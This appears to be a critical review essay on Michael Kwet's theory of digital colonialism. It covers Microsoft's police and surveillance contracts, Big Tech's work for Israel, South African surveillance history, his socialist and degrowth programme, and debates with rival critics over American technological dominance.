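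The article's sharpest criticism concerned facial recognition. In June 2020 Microsoft promised not to sell its own facial recognition software to American police until there was regulation. Kwet pointed out that Veritone, a Microsoft partner, was still offering facial recognition to police on Azure, and that Microsoft listed the product in its online store. He shows that the promise left out much of the business, which those who praised it had largely ignored, though he does not show that Microsoft broke it.

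Kwet argues that Microsoft cannot claim to be neutral about what its cloud customers do, because it would close the account of anyone who ran a sex-trafficking service on Azure. The example proves that Microsoft can refuse customers, but not that it should refuse the police, since trafficking is a crime and police work is a lawful public function. To make that case, Kwet needs his further evidence about racist policing and about two black men in Detroit whom officers wrongly arrested after false facial recognition matches.

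Microsoft had already announced that the Los Angeles police and other forces stored video on Azure, as Fortune (2015) reported. Kwet says that his material was publicly available. His contribution was to put it together, and he admitted that he could not tell from old announcements which deals were still in force.

Kwet published his reporting on prisons separately, in Al Jazeera in December 2020, and summarises it in the handbook's introduction, *The Golden Age of Racial Surveillance*. Microsoft had adapted its New York system for prisons and was advertising it on a British government website as a way to "virtually patrol" them. In the introduction, he names no prison that had bought it. He also found a Moroccan partner of Microsoft, Netopia, whose prison software included "escape management". He told The Good Robot that he could not say whether Moroccan prisons used the software, because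 the company had not answered him.

According to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition*, Microsoft later tightened a rule to ban police everywhere from using its Azure OpenAI service for live facial recognition on body and dashboard cameras. The ban covers only that service, and Microsoft continued the wider business that Kwet described. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's ties with ICE come under fire* mentions reports that the US immigration enforcement agency had tripled the data it kept on Azure in six months.

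In their introduction to the Good Robot interview, the hosts wrongly said that South African prisons relied on Microsoft. Kwet said in the interview that Microsoft "funds" militaries and police. He later corrected the claim about militaries, saying that Microsoft collaborates with them, but he did not correct the claim about police. That claim has some basis in New York, where, by Kwet's account, the police receive 30% of the revenue when Microsoft sells their joint system elsewhere. In most of the cases he describes, though, the police pay Microsoft.

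### American companies and Israel

Kwet drew mostly on other people's reporting for his Truthdig article *The Big Tech Behind Israel's Digital Apartheid*. Its main example is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Amazon and Google supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including the military. The article also covers Microsoft's work for the army and an IBM system that holds personal information on Palestinians and supports the permits they need for work, medical care and family reunification. Kwet does not quote a reply from any of the companies, and he admits that little is publicly known about how Israel uses Nimbus.

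The IBM system resembles the South African pass laws more closely than anything in Parkhurst does. A state runs it, Palestinians need its permits, and soldiers at checkpoints can turn people back. It is a weaker example of digital colonialism, because Israel controls the Palestinians and the American companies are its suppliers. Kwet nevertheless calls Nimbus an "especially stark example" of digital colonialism, and he criticises the workers' campaign against it for suggesting that Amazon and Google could do good if their staff had more say.

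Later reporting strengthened his claim about Microsoft. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* that Israel was relying on the company's cloud for a vast surveillance programme, summarised in the headline as "a million calls an hour".

### *The Cambridge Handbook of Race and Surveillance*

The handbook Kwet edited came out in 2023, with 16 chapters by 24 scholars. It let him connect these investigations to a longer history. He argues in the introduction that dominant racial groups have used surveillance throughout modern history to control and exploit others, and that scholars have paid too much attention to the United States and Europe. The chapters range from Britain's "criminal tribes" in colonial India to Canada's residential schools and police officers in the schools of Charlotte, North Carolina.

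Alfred McCoy's chapter gives the clearest account of how surveillance methods spread. After conquering the Philippines, the American army policed the islands using telegraphs, typewriters and card files, and the officer Ralph Van Deman later applied the same methods in the United States. During the First World War he helped run a force of 350,000 civilian informers, who wrote more than a million pages of reports on German Americans in fourteen months. Most of the people they reported on were white, so even in this case war and politics, as well as race, influenced who was watched.

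Some of the book's other chapters are hard to reconcile with Kwet's statement that digital technology mainly serves "the interests of American empire". The Chinese Communist Party is responsible for the most extreme modern case in the book, the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Kwet also writes that the United States is "directly administering mass surveillance in South Africa", a stronger claim than his own reporting supports. His reporting shows a South African company running the camera network in Johannesburg's suburbs, and Microsoft testing patrol cars with two city police forces.

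Kwet's chapter on South Africa, which he first posted as *Surveillance in South Africa* (2020), begins with the paper passes that colonists used to control slaves' movements and enforce labour contracts. Because people could lose or swap papers, some authorities also branded workers' skin with symbols recorded in registers. Officials added fingerprints in the early twentieth century and computers under apartheid. American involvement grew over the same period. Mining engineers and investors from the United States pressed for better passes to control black miners long before IBM supplied the apartheid state.

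This history supports the claim of continuity. For several centuries the aim was to know who a black person was and whether he had permission to be where he was, which is close to what Parkhurst's security manager wanted. The history also explains why Kwet objects so strongly to IBM's 2011 agreement to help Johannesburg plan its policing. IBM had won the contract for apartheid's "Book of Life", the identity document for other racial groups, after losing the bid to make passbooks for black people. It has denied liability for what the state did, and in 2016 it defeated a lawsuit by black South Africans in the American courts.

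The comparison is weaker on law and power. As Kwet acknowledges, South Africa abolished race-based surveillance laws when it became a democracy. Black voters now choose the government, and politicians from both the African National Congress and its main rival have supported smart cameras. Companies that track phones for advertising want customers, while the mines wanted cheap workers who could not leave.

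Vumacam's missed targets and Gauteng's broken cameras may offer little reassurance, because the pass system also worked badly. Citing the historian Keith Breckenridge, Kwet writes that people burned their passbooks or forged the pages, and that the central registry fell hopelessly behind. The state never managed to track everyone, but the police could still stop any black person, demand a pass and make an arrest.

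## His programme for replacing Big Tech, and where other critics disagree

Kwet wants to take the digital economy out of private ownership, and does not think better rules for Microsoft or Vumacam would be enough. He explained how he would do this in "The Digital Tech Deal: A Socialist Framework for the Twenty-first Century", which *Race & Class* published in 2022, and in a shorter essay for ROAR Magazine that April, *Digital Ecosocialism* (Kwet, 2022). He did so again in a book, *Digital Degrowth* (Kwet, 2024). Degrowth is a planned cut in total material resource use, combined with redistribution of wealth.

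### The argument from limited resources

Kwet's programme starts from an ecological argument, which he set out on The Good Robot. He argued that the world has to cap its use of resources, because economies that keep growing will overheat the planet and destroy other species. Under a cap, growth can no longer end poverty by lifting everyone at once, so wealth has to move from rich people to poor people, both between countries and within them. He says technology companies move wealth from poor to rich, and calls them "inequality machines". He concludes that people should break up this system as quickly as possible.

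It is unclear how much Kwet wants to cut resource use. In the interview he spoke of reducing it "a little bit" and then fixing it. But in *Digital Ecosocialism* he cites estimates that the world can sustainably extract about 50 billion tons of materials a year and now extracts 100 billion, so extraction would have to fall by half. Shared equally, 50 billion tons is about six tons a person. People in rich countries would have to give up far more under such a programme than the interview suggests.

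The second step holds only if economies cannot grow without using more resources, which some economists on the left deny. The last step also needs more support, because even if technology companies concentrate wealth, governments could tax them and give the money to the poor. Kwet replies that such reforms leave private ownership in place and are "nationalist in orientation", presumably because the US government would spend Microsoft's taxes on Americans. That is a fair description of taxation today, but he also relies on taxes to help pay for computers and internet connections in poor countries.

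### What the Digital Tech Deal would change

The most far-reaching of the Deal's ten principles is to phase out intellectual property. Copyrights and patents let a company stop others from copying its code and designs, and charge for their use. Kwet cites the economist Dean Baker's estimate that they cost consumers an extra $1 trillion a year, a figure that covers far more than software. He thinks sharing knowledge freely would cut prices and act as a kind of reparations to the Global South.

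He also wants collective ownership of the physical equipment, including server farms, mobile phone towers and undersea cables. Communities would run local networks, as some already do, and an international consortium could maintain the undersea cables at cost. Social networks would have to exchange messages with one another, as email providers do. The public would own platforms that cannot work this way. People would keep their data on cheap personal servers or in "pods", and apps could read it only on terms the owner accepted.

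Kwet would replace private investment with public subsidies, an idea he borrows from Dan Hind's plan for a British Digital Cooperative, in which public bodies provide places for citizens to meet and take part in planning. Kwet would ban the advertising that people must put up with in exchange for "free" services, and list products in directories for anyone who wants to look. He would also replace the police, prisons and armies with community safety services, and give poor countries their own cloud infrastructure and research facilities.

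Much of this already exists on a small scale. Daire Ní Chnáimh, who reviewed the book for Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century (2025), mentions that all schools in the Indian state of Kerala use open-source software. Kwet wanted something similar for South Africa. Kwet admits that other projects cannot grow without help. The Fediverse, a group of independently run social networks that can exchange posts, cannot compete with Facebook's money unless the law forces Facebook to open up.

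Hardware is a harder problem than software. People can give free software away because copying it costs almost nothing, but a chip factory can't be copied that way. Ní Chnáimh, in *Digital Degrowth*, quotes Kwet's admission that "we need to figure out how to socialise the multifaceted supply chain across borders", and she thinks the plan fails at this point. The gap is serious because much of the control that Kwet describes comes from owning server farms and the chips inside them. Without patents, South Africans could use the chip designs, but they would still need a factory to make the chips.

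It is also unclear who would enforce the programme. Reparations, compulsory changes to Facebook and a worldwide limit on mining all seem to need powerful governments, yet Kwet draws on anarchism and wants to abolish the police. He notes that socialists disagree about how much the state should plan, and leaves the question open.

### Why he rejects antitrust, and what he would do instead

Kwet thinks supporters of antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and can break them up, mistake the size and unfair practices of a few companies for the whole problem. He argues that competition helps only people who have the means to compete, and more than half the world lives on less than $7.40 a day. Breaking Google into several American companies would still leave South Africans dependent on American companies.

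He also criticises European governments. In *Digital Ecosocialism* he lists France's €5 billion for technology start-ups, Germany's €3 billion for AI and the European Union's aim of doubling its number of billion-dollar start-ups from 122. He thinks these governments only want a larger share of the same business.

Kwet's argument about ownership is strong, but he dismisses antitrust too quickly. The transition he proposes depends on forcing large networks to work with small ones, and competition regulators are among the few officials who might have the power to do that. He could accept antitrust as a first step without accepting its supporters' idea of a good economy.

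Instead he proposes a boycott campaign, modelled on the one against companies that sold computers to the apartheid government. Public bodies would cancel contracts with the largest companies, universities would sell their shares, and states would impose sanctions on technology companies from the United States, China and elsewhere. He supports unions at Big Tech companies but compares them to unions at the East India companies, because they would protect the staff without changing the colonial business.

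South Africa's neglected policy on free software suggests how hard this would be, since getting officials to follow a policy may be harder than getting it adopted.

Reviewers of *Digital Degrowth* have had similar doubts. Ní Chnáimh calls the book convincing but sees "no straightforward path toward implementation", which she thinks is acceptable for now. In *Clear recommendation for everyone interested or active in tech-related issues*, a pseudonymous reader, bookpunk, found the seven mainly empirical chapters stronger than the final two, which cover the programme and how to achieve it. Those two seemed repetitive in places. Both reviewers are sympathetic to the book's aims, so their doubts about the practical part carry some weight.

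### Is degrowth necessary?

Robert Pollin and Jason Hickel discussed degrowth on Kwet's podcast, Tech Empire, in June 2021. Pollin is an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Hickel argues for degrowth in his book *Less is More*. Both want a Green New Deal, a large programme of investment to replace fossil fuels, but they disagree about whether economies can keep growing while this happens. Kwet sides with Hickel, whom he calls his "favourite entry point" to the subject. Both men have also argued their positions in print.

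Pollin thinks countries can "absolutely decouple" growth from emissions, so that output rises while emissions fall. He told Polychroniou, in *Degrowth Policies Cannot Avert Climate Crisis. We Need a Green New Deal*, that this would require investing about 2.5% of world output every year until 2050, while the world economy grew by about 3% a year. Between 2000 and 2014, 21 countries, including the United States and Germany, grew while their carbon dioxide emissions fell. Pollin calls this evidence modest.

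He uses the pandemic as evidence against degrowth. In 2020 the world economy shrank by 3.5%, with great hardship, and emissions fell by 6.4%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) calls for a cut of about 45% by 2030. By the United Nations estimate that Kwet cites, emissions would have to fall by 7.6% every year of the decade, which is more than they fell in 2020 even with the lockdowns.

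Hickel had already answered an earlier form of this argument in *A response to Pollin and Chomsky* (2020). He wrote that supporters of degrowth also want renewable energy, and that none of them proposes to end emissions by shrinking the economy to nothing. They argue that a society can switch to renewables sooner if it uses less energy. He cites an IPCC scenario in which world energy use falls by 40% by 2050. He would cut back wasteful production, such as SUVs, industrial beef and advertising, and keep people employed through a shorter working week and a public job guarantee.

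Hickel is right that a sudden lockdown does not test that plan. Pollin's point about jobs is stronger. In Truthout's *Here's What a Green New Deal Looks Like in Practice*, Pollin considers a 10% fall in world output, four times the fall of 2007–09, when global unemployment rose by more than 30 million. He had seen no convincing account of how to avoid mass unemployment in such a contraction. Hickel names policies that might help, but his reply does not show that they would work on that scale.

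The two also measure different things. Pollin's 21 countries reduced carbon dioxide emissions, while Hickel also worries about mining, farming and the loss of species, which clean electricity does not stop. Solar panels and batteries need minerals, mostly from the Global South. Kwet calls counting only emissions "carbon tunnel vision", and Pollin's figures cover only emissions, so they do not rebut this criticism. Kwet's evidence is that resource use has historically followed economic growth closely. That is a good reason to worry, but emissions also followed growth for a long time before some countries cut them while their economies grew. The second step of Kwet's argument may be right, but he has not proved it.

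Kwet calls the technology sector one of the leading drivers of the crisis. He says it produced 4% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 and that its energy use was rising by 9% a year. That is a lot for one sector, but closing all of it would leave 96% of emissions. His case therefore depends largely on what technology does for other industries. Microsoft sells AI tools to oil companies, and Amazon makes it easier to buy cheap clothes. His argument needs an estimate of how much less oil companies would extract without the software, but *Digital Ecosocialism* does not give one.

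Much of the Digital Tech Deal would make sense even if Pollin is right. The case for free software in schools, for example, doesn't depend on a limit on world mining. The principle on patents and copyrights may even work against degrowth, since consumers who saved a trillion dollars a year on them would probably spend much of it on more goods.

### Who is colonised?

For Kwet, the colonised are the people of the Global South. Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego have a rival theory, "data colonialism". They think companies are seizing human life, in the form of data, much as European powers once seized land. Couldry and Mejias (2021) argue in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* that this can happen wherever people live, though it does most harm in places that colonial powers once ruled. They see two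 centres of this power, the West and China.

They criticise Kwet for writing only about American companies and saying little about Chinese ones in Africa. They also suggest that his theory could be redescribed as "global surveillance capitalism" in places still marked by colonial rule. This redescription leaves out dependence, which is central to Kwet's theory. A school that runs Microsoft Windows depends on Microsoft even if the program collects no data.

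When the Chinese app WeChat collects data about people in China, Couldry and Mejias can call it data colonialism. In Kwet's terms it is surveillance capitalism but not digital colonialism, because no foreign power is in control. His usage is closer to the ordinary meaning of colonialism, rule by outsiders, but theirs makes it easier to explain what American and Kenyan Facebook users have in common.

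Renata Ávila Pinto, another critic of digital colonialism, is harder to classify. As Couldry and Mejias summarise her 2018 work, she writes, like Kwet, about Big Tech in the Global South and the dependency, surveillance and political influence that Big Tech's tools bring. But she describes this as feudalism as well as colonialism. Feudalism suggests a division between a few lords and many dependants, which can exist within a single country. On that view, the owners of a South African camera network would be on the same side as the owners of Google, while Kwet's theory separates them by country.

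In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian argues that talk of empire stirs people up but explains little that the word "capitalism" doesn't already explain. He says users get pleasure from their phones, and more than half of Americans have a stake in technology companies through shares, funds or pensions. He also points out that empires ruled through local intermediaries, whom historians call compradors.

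The argument about pensions is a problem for anyone who thinks Americans are a colonised people, but much less of a problem for Kwet, who already places the beneficiaries in rich countries. His research also includes people and institutions that resemble compradors, such as the officials who chose Microsoft and the university that accepted its money.

In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) replied to Slobodian in December. They accept that capitalism still organises the world, but they define colonialism by the drive to seize vast assets for an elite and a way of thinking that justifies it. They point to companies that train AI on the work of artists and writers. This is a good example, but the definition is so broad that it would also cover many oil and mining companies.

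Slobodian reports that Kwet's 2019 article has more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar, compared with more than 2,000 for Couldry and Mejias's 2018 article on data colonialism. Not all citations are endorsements, and Couldry and Mejias cite Kwet partly to disagree with him.

### Does the United States still dominate?

Kwet's theory depends on the claim that American companies dominate digital technology nearly everywhere outside the United States and China. In a 2021 essay for the Transnational Institute, Kwet lists the fields they lead, including search engines, office software, cloud services and the operating systems of phones and computers. He accepts that Chinese companies have large shares abroad in 5G equipment (Huawei), security cameras (Hikvision) and social media (TikTok). He told The Good Robot that Russia is a partial exception too.

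Much of the list is hard to dispute, but he pads it with entries such as the taxi company Lyft and the streaming service Hulu, which then did almost all their business in North America.

His numbers are less exact than his claim. He uses work by the economist Sean Starrs, who credits American companies with 76% of profits in software and services among the world's largest listed companies, against 10% for Chinese ones. According to Ní Chnáimh, the book puts the American share of the world's cloud infrastructure at 73%, against 6% for China, and of the semiconductor market at 48%, against 7%. These gaps are very large, but the figures are worldwide, so they include sales inside the United States, which Kwet's claim leaves out. They also don't cover the last two years.

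At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models are American, but the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind. Slobodian writes that China has built all the hardware and software it needs except for the most advanced AI chips.

A South African university that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines need not send its data to anybody, and it can often modify the model. It is therefore not simply swapping American control for Chinese control, and by Kwet's standards such a model is closer to Free Software than a chatbot on an American company's servers. But many users will have to rent the machines. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* says that companies that own clouds, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the best placed to profit from AI, because developers need more and more computing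 power. American companies can therefore earn money even when the model comes from China. Kwet's claim looks better supported for infrastructure than for AI models.

Slobodian wants governments to use their sovereignty, as Brazil did when it enforced its laws against Elon Musk's X and promoted data centres at home. Kwet would probably find that inadequate, given what he says about European governments. Yet a Brazilian-owned cloud, even one run for profit, would reduce the foreign control that he calls colonial. A policy can therefore advance his aim of ending American control without advancing his aim of ending capitalism.

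### What Kwet says about AI

Kwet thinks that technology can be neutral "only in the most abstract sense". He told The Good Robot that one might call computers, software and perhaps artificial intelligence neutral, but that the word fits less well as a technology becomes more specific. He considers facial recognition less neutral, and a nuclear bomb hardly neutral at all. The Digital Tech Deal roughly follows this scale. It would ban autonomous weapons and tightly regulate AI that might do some good, while limiting its place in society. Kwet does not discuss AI alignment or catastrophic risk from AI in the interview or either essay.

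He says more about the people who prepare the data. AI companies pay workers to label images and other material so that their systems can learn from it, and Kwet counts this, like content moderation, as menial work left to poor countries. Posada (2026) supports him in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, which draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and argues that the AI industry depends on inequality within and between countries. Kwet's own examples of low-paid labelling come from Africa and China, but some of the workers in China may be labelling data for companies in their own country.
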